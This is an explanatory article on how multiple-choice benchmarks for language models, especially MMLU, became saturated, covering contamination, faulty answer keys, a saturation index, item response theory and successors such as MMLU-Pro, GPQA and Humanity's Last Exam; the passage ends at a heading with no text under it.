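# Benchmark saturation and the reformatting of old multiple-choice tests for language models

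## What multiple-choice benchmarks measure and how MMLU wore out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. For large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, the standard benchmark for several years was Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. When MMLU appeared in 2020, the best model tested answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. By mid-2024, models from several companies scored about 88%. The leading models have since come so close to the highest score achievable in practice that the gaps between them are too small to trust, a condition researchers call saturation.

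### The parts of a multiple-choice test

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) includes a question that asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100. The options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The question, its options and its answer key, here B, together make up an item. The wrong options are called distractors, and these three are not equally good. Someone who subtracts 25 from 100 and forgets to count both ends of the list will choose A, but few people would choose C or D. A test-taker with only a rough idea of the answer can rule out those two and guess between A and B, which makes the item easier than it looks.

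The usual score is accuracy, the share of items on which the chosen option matches the answer key. Random choice among four options gives 25% on average, the guessing floor, so a low score can greatly overstate how many items a model can answer without guessing. If a model can answer a share k of the items and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. An accuracy of 43.9%, which OpenAI's GPT-3 reached in 2020, corresponds to a k of only about 25%, while an accuracy of 90% corresponds to about 87%. Models with partial knowledge can rule out a wrong option or two before guessing, which improves their odds, so at a given accuracy the share they can answer without guessing is lower still.

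Accuracy scores also don't show how a model went wrong. Asked how many chromosomes human somatic cells have, GPT-3 chose 23, the number of pairs, with 97.5% confidence. The correct answer is 46, so the response scored zero, the same as a wrong random guess.

### Why the format became standard

Benchmarks use multiple choice mostly because it is easy to grade. Hendrycks and colleagues considered having models write free text but rejected the idea because such text was hard to evaluate and the field had no standard metric for it. In their test, the prompt opens with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, continues with up to five solved examples, then gives the new question and stops just before the answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A script takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability and compares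 it with the answer key. Grading therefore needs no human reader, and each question requires only one short prediction. Human exams also supply ready-made questions and answer keys.

Even with exact grading, published scores were not comparable. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) complained that developers often produced their scores in inconsistent or problematic ways, and built a public leaderboard that used the same prompts for every model.

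Newer models have complicated grading further. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it gives a final answer. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length by default, usually by rewarding correct final answers. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, was an early example. With such a model, the grading script cannot simply read the probabilities of the four letters at the end of the prompt, so it has to find the chosen letter somewhere in a long text. For a chain-of-thought version of MMLU, *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) added parsing rules and used both a strict and a flexible way of extracting the letter. Choosing such rules takes a little judgement, even though each question has four fixed options.

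### From near chance to 90%

Dan Hendrycks, then at UC Berkeley, and six co-authors released MMLU in September 2020. They made it because models had matched or outperformed people on two earlier language-understanding benchmarks, GLUE and SuperGLUE, within about a year of each one's release. Students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. The test itself uses 14,079 of the questions, and the rest serve as solved examples or help researchers choose settings.

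For comparison with people, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. They estimated that experts would score about 89.8%, but this is a rough figure based on the 95th percentile of real test-takers where that was available and educated guesses where it was not.

The first models did badly. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about the same as guessing. The largest reached 43.9%, and UnifiedQA, a smaller model with extra training on other question sets, reached 48.9%. GPT-3's scores ranged from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry. MMLU's creators thought it was likely to be "an enduring and informative goalpost", and they were unsure whether making models larger would be enough to solve it.

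A group of 73 competitive forecasters had predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported that DeepMind's model Gopher had already reached 60% in December 2021. Three months later, its much smaller successor Chinchilla scored 67.6%, as DeepMind reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and so passed the second forecast fifteen months early. Chinchilla exceeded 90% in four subjects (high-school government and politics, international law, sociology and US foreign policy) but did worse than Gopher in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Scores approached the maximum first in subjects that depend on remembering facts. The easy part of a test usually stops separating models in this way long before the average score is high enough to cause concern.

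By mid-2024 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B all stood at about 88%.

In 2026, laboratories still report MMLU for some kinds of model, including base models, which have had the main training on text but not the later training that turns them into assistants. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek lists 87.8%, 88.7% and 90.1% for three of its base models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Developers of small models also report MMLU, and these models still have headroom on the test, meaning distance between the best score and the ceiling. The five models in the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) score between 62.1% and 74.2%.

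Reports on the strongest assistants now largely omit the original MMLU. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has no section on the English test but covers a version in 42 languages, on which Fable 5.1 averages 94.0%, Fable 5 93.6% and Opus 5 92.5%. Those averages include languages with far less training text, such as Yoruba and Chichewa, so the English scores are presumably no lower. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page opens with research mathematics, interactive puzzles and software exploits rather than MMLU.

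DeepSeek's three base models are within 2.3 points of each other on MMLU, but they score 28.3%, 30.1% and 55.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions without answer options. The largest model evidently has much more factual knowledge than the other two, and almost none of this difference appears in the MMLU scores.

### Three reasons for scores to bunch at the top

The simplest explanation is that the models learned the material. MMLU's construct, the ability it is meant to measure, is broad academic and professional knowledge and the skill to apply it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the top models, and points out that this need not be bad, because if the test was valid, the task may simply have been solved. There is decent evidence that MMLU scores reflect real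 ability. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) tested 80 base models on MMLU and measured how compactly each could encode scientific papers and computer code, a task with no questions or answer options. The two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of −0.884 (negative because better models need less space). Such close agreement would be odd if MMLU rewarded only familiarity with its questions. But the models varied widely in strength, so the correlation could be just as strong even if the order of the top five were pure noise.

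A less flattering explanation is that the models had seen the test. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well by recall on questions it could not otherwise answer. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put this and the first explanation into one formula for the discriminating power d of a single item:

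d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of the leading models, and z is the item's exposure, from 0 to 1. The function φ peaks when θ equals c, so an item far too easy or far too hard for current models does little to distinguish between them. As models learn, c rises and the first factor shrinks for every easy item. Leaks raise z, so even an item of the right difficulty loses its value.

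Esposito and Zhang use z to cover both leaked items and training aimed at a benchmark's format or scoring rule. Writing new questions with the same four lettered options would solve the leakage but not the format training. Reformatting the old questions does roughly the opposite, since a model that has memorised an item may still recognise it in the new format.

When they released MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had already memorised its questions. If it had, it should have found their wording unusually predictable and answered them unusually well. Instead, across the 57 subjects, more predictable wording tended to go with lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.43 without solved examples in the prompt and −0.56 with them. They also noted that most of their sources kept questions and answers on separate pages. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-3 had not memorised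 the test, though averages over whole subjects could easily miss a few hundred memorised questions. It doesn't apply to models whose developers collected training data after September 2020, when the questions and answers were put online together.

UnifiedQA's results were an early hint that training on a test's format can raise scores. With 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), it beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU after training on other question sets but not on MMLU itself. Its accuracy also fell by several points when the researchers left out a marker that closes the input. However, training on questions cannot fully explain UnifiedQA's performance. When the same team trained GPT-2 on UnifiedQA's multiple-choice questions and some of MMLU's own, it scored only 32.4%, compared with 43.7% for a UnifiedQA model about twice its size. They attributed the difference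 to the larger body of text used to train UnifiedQA.

Most of the remaining errors may come from the test. Some of MMLU's answer keys are wrong and some of its questions have no single right answer, so a model that answered every question correctly would still score below 100%. A model could exceed that score only by giving the wrong answers listed in the key, through luck or memorization, so a score that is too high would be a sign of contamination.

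Wrong answer keys do not seem to explain most of the errors that base models make on MMLU. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) describes MMLU-Redux as 3,000 MMLU questions from 30 subjects, re-annotated by hand to remove errors. DeepSeek's best base model scores 90.1% on MMLU and 90.8% on these corrected questions, a much smaller gain than we would expect if wrong keys accounted for most of the ten points it lacks. The comparison is rough, because the corrected set covers only about half of the subjects, and because a model that had memorised wrong keys would lose points from the correction, which would hide part of the gain. Still, most of the model's errors seem to be real. Faulty questions could account for a much larger share of the errors made by reasoning models that score in the mid-nineties, since those models make fewer errors and the faulty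 questions are still in the test.

### Replace, repair or ask differently

A laboratory that wants to compare strong models must therefore either replace MMLU with a new, harder successor benchmark or repair its faulty items. A successor takes a lot of expert time to build and may not stay difficult for long. In *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the testing firm Vals AI reports that the best model in June 2026 had already scored 91.5% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Repairing the faulty items makes MMLU scores more accurate but does not make the good questions any harder.

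An easy way to renew an old benchmark is a format transformation, a rule that changes how existing items are presented or graded without adding new questions. Even a simple one can change scores a lot. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on a family of small models, gives MMLU scores for base models from two runs. One run used the usual five solved examples. The other used a cloze format, in which the prompt normally leaves out the lettered options and the script checks which option's text the model rates as the most probable continuation. One model scored 76.7% in the first run and 48.0% in the cloze run, while another scored 71.9% and 49.2%. The change of format created plenty of headroom but also reversed the order of the two models, and the four scores don't show which order reflects their knowledge of the 57 subjects.

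## Deciding whether a benchmark is saturated

A laboratory has no reason to replace or reformat a test that still separates its models, and a test can still do this when scores are high. Five models spread between 85% and 95% are easy to rank, but five models within a point of each other at 60% may be impossible to rank. Deciding whether a benchmark is saturated therefore requires comparing the gaps between scores with the noise in them, and then working out how much higher a score could go.

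### Saturation and stagnation

Under the full definition that Akhtar and colleagues use, a benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but still far below that ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated. Stagnation can come from a weakness that all current models share or from a noisy scoring method, and a better model may end it. In their conference slides, Akhtar and colleagues give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, where a breakthrough in model design made scores start rising again.

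This definition does not depend on human performance. Models can all beat people at a task and still differ from one another, and estimates of human performance are often unreliable, as MMLU's estimate for experts is.

### How the saturation index works

Akhtar and colleagues turned their definition into a number between 0 and 1 that anyone can compute from a public leaderboard. The inputs are the number of items n, the best score s₁ and the fifth-best score s₅, with scores written as fractions.

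They begin by shrinking the test. Instead of n they use an effective size,

n_eff = n^α, with α = 0.5 by default,

so 10,000 items count as 100. The benchmarks in their study ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and at their true sizes the largest ones would have seemed to have almost no noise at all.

The effective size gives the standard error of the gap between the first and fifth models, which is the typical amount by which the gap would change if researchers drew a fresh set of similar questions:

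SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff )

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives the normalised range, R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, a signal-to-noise ratio. The index is then

S = exp(−R²)

S equals 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it drops quickly towards 0 as the gap between their scores becomes larger than the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call S very high at 0.9 or above, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below 0.01.

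Suppose a test has 14,000 items, about as many as MMLU, and the best and fifth-best models score 93% and 91%. The result depends almost entirely on α:

| α | Effective items | Standard error of the gap | R | S | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 38 points | 0.05 | 0.997 | very high |
| 0.5 | 118 | 3.5 points | 0.57 | 0.72 | high |
| 1 | 14,000 | 0.32 points | 6.2 | practically 0 | very low |

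The row for α = 1 uses the standard calculation for 14,000 independent questions, which makes the two-point gap six times its standard error. With the default setting, the same results count as evidence of high saturation.

Some extra allowance for noise is reasonable, because scores also vary with the prompt and the rules for extracting answers, and that variation doesn't shrink as a test gets longer. But Akhtar and colleagues did not measure this noise. They chose α = 0.5 as a compromise, and for a test of this size it multiplies the ordinary standard error by about eleven. Two models at this level would have to differ by nearly seven points for the gap to count as significant at the usual 95% level.

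Their sensitivity check shows that the labels depend heavily on the index's settings. Only 18.3% of their benchmarks kept the same label when they changed α from 0.5 to 1, and only 23.3% did when they changed it to 0. When they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% kept the same label. Most of the benchmarks that changed label moved to a neighbouring one, and the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92. The index is therefore decent evidence that one benchmark is more saturated than another, but poor evidence that any particular benchmark is saturated.

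The labels can also conflict with the significance test that Akhtar and colleagues propose. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard expert-written questions, the top five models spanned 11.4 points, with a standard error of 9.3. Akhtar and colleagues call the resulting index of 0.22 low and say the benchmark still has strong discriminating power. Yet R is 1.23, well below the 1.96 that their criterion requires, so by that criterion the five models are statistically indistinguishable.

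A more basic limitation is that the index doesn't account for a benchmark's true ceiling. Outsiders rarely know that ceiling, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far instead, which puts the best model at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench, whose makers regularly update its questions, gets an index of 0.99 even though its top scores are about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues had to look at the scores to interpret this as stagnation.

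Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, sorted benchmarks by type of task and found the same ambiguity. The maths benchmarks with a high index all had near-perfect top scores, while most of the writing benchmarks had a high index and top scores well below the maximum. Majumdar attributes the lower writing scores to prompts that don't contain enough information to determine which answer a reader will prefer. If so, the writing scores have reached a real limit, and better models won't raise them.

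### Age, size and format across 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues set α to 0.5 and computed the index for 60 text benchmarks, drawn largely from developers' own reports and widely cited papers. The index was high or very high for 29 of them, including 14 at 0.9 or above. A team of 23 researchers recorded properties of each benchmark, such as its age and answer format, to find out which kinds become saturated. A different α would change the labels of most of the 60 benchmarks, so the count of 29 is uncertain. Comparisons between groups of benchmarks should be more reliable, because their order barely changes with α.

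Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. Of those released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% had a high or very high index, against 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, and the mean index was 0.51 for the newer group and 0.60 for the older. This trend is not statistically significant on its own. Age is one of the two most consistent predictors in a regression that includes nine kinds of property, but with only 60 benchmarks, such a regression can easily find patterns by chance. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually optimise their models for any fixed target. MMLU's history makes that seem plausible, but a single snapshot of 60 leaderboards can't show it happening.

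The number of items is the other consistent predictor, but this finding follows partly from the formula. Because n enters the standard error, a longer test gets a lower index for the same gap. The models at 93% and 91% have an index of 0.72 on 14,000 items but would have 0.94 on 500. Longer tests measure small gaps more precisely, so the advice to write more questions is sound, but the correlation adds little independent support for it.

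Keeping the test questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, which is too few to rule out even a large effect. Akhtar and colleagues therefore go too far when they treat the hypothesis that privacy matters as rejected.

The comparison of answer formats has better sample sizes, with 28 benchmarks in closed formats such as multiple choice and 31 with open-ended answers. The two groups showed no meaningful difference in saturation. The study is inconsistent about whether age distorts this comparison. One passage lists format among the properties confounded by age, and another reports that the two groups have similar ages (p = 0.40). In either case, the result doesn't show whether removing a test's answer options would renew it, because the two groups contain different questions on different subjects and the study has no data on what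 happens when the same questions change format. A converted test could gain a lot of headroom at once and still saturate as fast as any other.

Several other apparent effects are hard to separate from age. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months against 49. Benchmarks with documented quality problems were more saturated, but also about 20 months older. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, although Akhtar and colleagues caution that age may still explain part of the difference.

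### The ceiling set by faulty items

A model's score has to be judged against the highest score the answer key allows. For MMLU, the best evidence comes from Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, who describe how 14 experts checked 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects. The resulting 5,700 questions form the full version of MMLU-Redux. For each one, the experts asked whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the key named that option. Weighting the subjects by size, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of MMLU is faulty:

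| Fault | Estimated share of MMLU |
|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47% |
| Unclear options | 0.44% |
| No correct option | 0.62% |
| More than one correct option | 1.54% |
| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42% |

A model that knew everything the test asks but had never seen the key would score 98% if it lost only the items with a wrong key or no correct option. If it also lost half of the remaining faulty items, it would score about 96%. It would score 93.5% if it lost every faulty item, but that is too pessimistic, because an unclear question may still have an obvious intended answer, and a model choosing between two correct options will often pick the one in the key.

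A model at 93% could therefore be half a point or five points from the ceiling. Even if it were near the ceiling, it might not have mastered the material. If the model matched the key on half of the faulty items, it would be answering about 96% of the sound ones correctly and getting roughly 500 of them wrong.

Faulty questions are concentrated in a few subjects, where they clearly limit the scores models can reach. In virology, the experts found faults in 57 of 100 questions, 33 of which had wrong answer keys. One answer marked correct recommends sending the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. The best models that Gema and colleagues list scored only 60% on all the virology questions but up to 93% on the sound ones. The experts found no faults in nine other subjects, including philosophy and college physics.

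The overall estimate of 6.49 points is less precise than its two decimal places suggest, since sampling alone leaves an uncertainty of about one point in either direction. Professional law is MMLU's largest subject, and the 18 law questions that the experts flagged contribute about two of the 6.49 points. The experts also did not always agree on what counted as a fault. Their agreement on virology was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

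Gema and colleagues report that faulty items change the rankings. In virology, removing them moved Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 16th to joint first, but only 43 questions remained, and the models tied for first were just one question ahead of those tied for fifth. Gema and colleagues also found that in professional law and formal logic, models did at least as well on faulty items as on sound ones, which they took as possible evidence of memorisation. But most of the flagged questions in both subjects have more than one correct option, so a model could often match the key without having seen it.

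More recent audits suggest that the estimate of 6.49% may be low. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used patterns in models' answers to find faulty questions. Models that do well on the rest of a test should be right more often on a sound question. For each of nine benchmarks, people reviewed the 50 questions that broke this pattern most clearly, and up to 84% of the 50 had real flaws. Two medical professionals found recurring problems in MMLU's clinical knowledge and professional medicine questions. In one question, the answer marked correct was that blood lactate falls during intense exercise. Gema's experts had flagged only one question in 100 in each of these subjects.

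The grading script can also lower the highest score a model can reach. Truong and colleagues inspected the first 100 of their questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and judged about 30 to be invalid, nearly all because of grading. In one case the script accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". A model that always writes prices with cents would lose points on such questions even when its arithmetic was correct.

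Audits based on models' answers are good for finding faulty questions but not for counting them, because they miss many. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared its automatic warning signs with expert labels on 373 MMLU questions. Nine of these were faulty, and the warning signs caught between two and four of them.

Newer tests can have a low ceiling too. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 without changes, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the verified version. That is close to the 11.4 points that separated the top five models in the example above, so faulty questions on a hard test can shift scores by about as much as the differences between models that it is supposed to measure.

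### Which items still carry information

Average accuracy gives every item the same weight, although some items do far more than others to separate two models. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, gives each item its own curve. In the three-parameter version, a model with ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

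The letters differ from those in Esposito and Zhang's formula, where θ stood for difficulty and c for the models' capability. Here c is the guessing floor, about 0.25 with four options, and b is the item's difficulty. The curve rises from c towards 1 in an S shape and is halfway up when the model's ability, θ, equals b. The discrimination, a, sets how steeply it rises. Ability has no natural unit, so researchers usually set the tested models' average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

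An item helps to separate two models only if their chances of answering it differ, so it works best where its curve is steep. Item information measures this:

I(θ) = a² × [(P − c) / (1 − c)]² × (1 − P) / P

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. For a four-option item with a = 2 and b = 0, the values are:

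| Ability θ | Chance of a correct answer | Information |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 26% | 0.004 |
| 0 | 62.5% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 91% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 98.7% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.007 |

About eighty such items give as much information about a model at ability 3 as one gives about a model at ability 0. They are just as uninformative about very weak models, because nearly all of those models' correct answers are guesses.

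As P approaches 1, the last factor in the formula approaches 0. An item that every model passes adds one point to each model's score, so the gaps between scores stay the same. An item that every model fails also leaves the gaps unchanged. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, had to set aside 1,685 of their 20,986 items, or 8%, because every text-generating model in their panel gave the same answer. Their panel ranged from a model with 0.8 billion parameters to the most capable ones available. A panel of only leading models would presumably agree on many more items.

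The two models at 93% and 91% make 980 and 1,260 errors on 14,000 questions. Even if they never failed the same question, their results would differ on only 2,240 questions, or 16%. Both models answer at least 84% of the questions correctly, so those questions don't affect which model scores higher.

Land and Bikel used a fourth parameter to look for wrong answer keys. In the three-parameter curve, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as model ability increases. They replaced this limit with a value d, which can fall when strong models keep rejecting the keyed answer. For each item, they checked whether the answers of 114 models fitted d = 1 or d = 0 better. They flagged the item if d = 0 fitted better, which meant that stronger models were less likely to choose the keyed answer. They tested this on seven benchmarks, not including the original MMLU. Of the 200 most suspicious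 items, 95% were mislabelled according to reference labels that GPT-5.4 assigned after weighing the judgements of several strong models.

That figure partly reflects agreement among strong models, which were used both to flag suspect items and to provide most of the evidence against them. Land and Bikel's human review found that GPT-5.4 caught many real faults but sometimes accepted the key when no single answer was clearly best. They also note that a distractor that fools all strong models produces the same pattern as a wrong key. So a person has to check each flagged item before anyone removes it, or the test may lose some of its few remaining hard questions.

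Item response theory also makes simplifying assumptions that fit language models poorly. It usually gives each model a single ability for the whole test, although a model may be much better at law than at algebra. It assumes that models err independently once ability and difficulty are taken into account, but many models share training data, so they may make the same mistakes. Estimates from 100 related models are therefore less certain than estimates from 100 unrelated test-takers.

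### Checking a test in practice

The easiest check is a confidence interval for the gap between two models. Both have answered the same questions, so the calculation should use the questions that only one of them got right. In the example, the gap is 280 questions and there are at most 2,240 disagreements, so the standard error is at most about 47 questions, the square root of 2,240. At its widest, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1.3 to 2.7 points. If an interval includes zero, the test has not established which model is better. If it excludes zero, repeating the run with different prompts shows whether the gap persists.

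The next step is to estimate the ceiling, because a statistically significant gap can still come from faulty questions. At the error rate that Gema and colleagues found, 14,000 items would include about 900 faulty ones, more than three times the gap between the two models. The model at 93% might just match the incorrect answer keys more often. Scoring both models on only the sound questions in MMLU-Redux would test this, but the smaller number of questions would widen the interval.

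After that, one should count the sound items that still help tell the models apart because some models pass them and others fail. The count needs item-by-item results, ideally from several runs, because a model can pass an item once by luck. If faulty items account for most of the disagreements, the test no longer distinguishes between these models, even if the confidence interval excludes zero.

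These results apply only to the models being compared. The MMLU scores of the five small models in the Mellum2 report span about 22 ordinary standard errors. Even with α = 0.5, their saturation index is only about 0.02, compared with 0.72 for the leading models in the example. A laboratory that trains models of this size can still use MMLU to compare them.

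## Replacing the test or cleaning it

When MMLU becomes too easy for a laboratory's models, the laboratory can look for harder questions or clean up the existing ones. The best-known successor, *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), does both. It keeps the harder part of MMLU, adds problems from other sources and gives most questions ten options instead of four.

### Building MMLU-Pro

Wang and colleagues merged MMLU's 57 subjects into 14 and gave the questions to eight small open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. They dropped every question that at least five of the models answered correctly. This removed 5,886 of the 13,937 questions (42%), including 60% of those in business and 57% in history, but only 16% in maths.

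They then added problems from a science and engineering website, TheoremQA, whose questions require applying a theorem, and SciBench, a set of college science problems. The website had worked solutions but no answer options. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, extracted a short answer from each solution and wrote three distractors, and people checked the extracted answers. The model later wrote six more distractors for each question, including those from MMLU. Most of the new questions are in the sciences. About 93% of the engineering questions come from the website, while law, history, philosophy and health still consist entirely of MMLU questions.

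Experts reviewed the result in two phases. They first checked the answer keys and discarded questions that lacked information or did not suit multiple choice. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then flagged distractors that might be correct, and the experts examined them. Among the questions from MMLU, they found 350 wrong answers, 385 unusable questions and 1,953 cases of a correct option marked as wrong. The last figure is equal to about a quarter of the 8,051 MMLU questions left after the first filter, so distractors written by a model need a lot of checking. Any correct distractors that Gemini missed are probably still in the test.

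The finished benchmark has 12,032 questions. Because the experts deleted bad distractors without replacing them, 17% of the questions have fewer than ten options, and the average is 9.47. Random guessing gets about 11% of the questions right, compared with 25% on MMLU.

### MMLU-Pro's first results and its scores in 2026

In 2024, the models that Wang and colleagues tested scored 16 to 33 points lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. For five of them, they also compared chain-of-thought reasoning with answering directly:

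| Model | MMLU, direct | MMLU, reasoning | MMLU-Pro, direct | MMLU-Pro, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 88.7% | 53.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.7% | 86.5% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Phi-3-medium | 78.0% | 79.4% | 47.5% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6% | 62.7% | 31.5% | 35.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 66.0% | 62.4% | 27.0% | 33.7% |

When the models used reasoning, the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo was 2.2 points on MMLU and 8.9 on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro scores also depended less on the wording of the prompt. Across 24 reasonable prompts, a model's MMLU score typically varied by 4 to 5 points and at most by 11, while its MMLU-Pro score typically varied by about 2 points and at most by 3.7. The larger gaps and smaller variation both made it easier to rank models.

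Extra options make guessing less successful, but that explains only part of the fall in scores. Suppose GPT-4o answered 85% of MMLU correctly without guessing and guessed blindly on the rest, which would give roughly its actual score of 88.7%. Ten options would lower that score to about 86%, but GPT-4o fell to 72.6%. The other 14 points must come from harder questions and from distractors that mislead a model with partial knowledge. Wang and colleagues changed the questions and the options together, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

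The MMLU-Pro paper takes the large gain from chain-of-thought as a sign that the benchmark requires more reasoning. That is plausible, since many of the added problems need several steps of calculation. But reasoning also lets a model compare ten similar options one by one, which could help even on purely factual questions. Either way, MMLU-Pro tests something somewhat different from MMLU, so a drop from 88% on MMLU to 73% on MMLU-Pro does not mean that a model knows less than its MMLU score suggested.

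By 2026, most of the room for improvement on *MMLU-Pro* was gone. The highest score on the leaderboard compiled by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis is 89.8%, for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Claude Opus 4.5 and the same Gemini model at another setting both have 89.5%. Artificial Analysis has since dropped the test from its combined index of model ability. Vals AI's best score, from June 2026, is slightly higher at 91.5%.

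Faulty answer keys probably don't account for most of the points models still lose. Experts who reviewed 120 of GPT-4o's errors attributed 39% to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge, 12% to calculation and only 2% to wrong annotations. If that 2% held for all of GPT-4o's errors, it would be about half a point of the total score. But the estimate rests on two or three questions, so the true figure could easily be several times larger.

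### GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

Two other successors rely on newly written questions. GPQA, from November 2023, is a multiple-choice test in biology, chemistry and physics. PhD-level experts wrote the questions, according to *GPQA Diamond* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The test's makers checked its difficulty by giving it to people. Experts scored 65% and skilled non-experts with web access scored 34%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page. Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard questions.

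Models now score far higher than those experts. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, and LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Gemini 4 Argon at 96.4%, from a test Epoch AI ran in October 2026. Vals AI describes the benchmark as saturated on its *GPQA Diamond* page and no longer runs it on new models. The top three models on that page are within 0.75 percentage points of each other, or about one and a half questions out of 198.

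The best models may even score above the benchmark's ceiling. LabIndex, another benchmark directory, reports an Epoch AI estimate that 5 to 10% of GPQA Diamond's questions are invalid, which would put the ceiling at about 95%. At least ten questions would then be invalid, but a model that scores 96.4% misses only about seven. Either the estimate is somewhat too high or the models match the answer key on some invalid questions, which they can do without having seen the key.

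Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 public questions, of which 24% are multiple choice and the rest have short exact answers. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that the project recruited nearly 1,000 specialists from 50 countries and offered $500,000 in prizes. The prizes come to $200 per public question, not counting the reviewers' time.

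Humanity's Last Exam tested every submitted question on leading models and kept only those that the models failed or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, which reviewers with graduate degrees narrowed down in two rounds. This filtering partly explains the low scores at launch, when GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 8.0%. GPT-5 later reached 25.3%.

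This method of selection also favours questions with wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question passes the first screen. Reviewers then had to catch the mistake in their own specialised field, and often didn't. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The test's makers partly confirmed this finding and started a version that they regularly update.

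The corrections by Zhai and colleagues support the same conclusion. They raised models' accuracy by 7 to 10 points overall, but by 30 to 40 points on questions with a faulty statement or answer. If the whole gain came from those questions, they would make up roughly a quarter of the test. The corrections also have limits, because Zhai and colleagues based them partly on models' answers.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have still risen quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Scale AI's May 2026 ranking with 46.4%, according to Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam* article. In September 2026, the test's makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2% on it, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. The rise from 46% to 80% reflects both better models and better questions, so it overstates how much the models improved.

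### How long a harder test lasts

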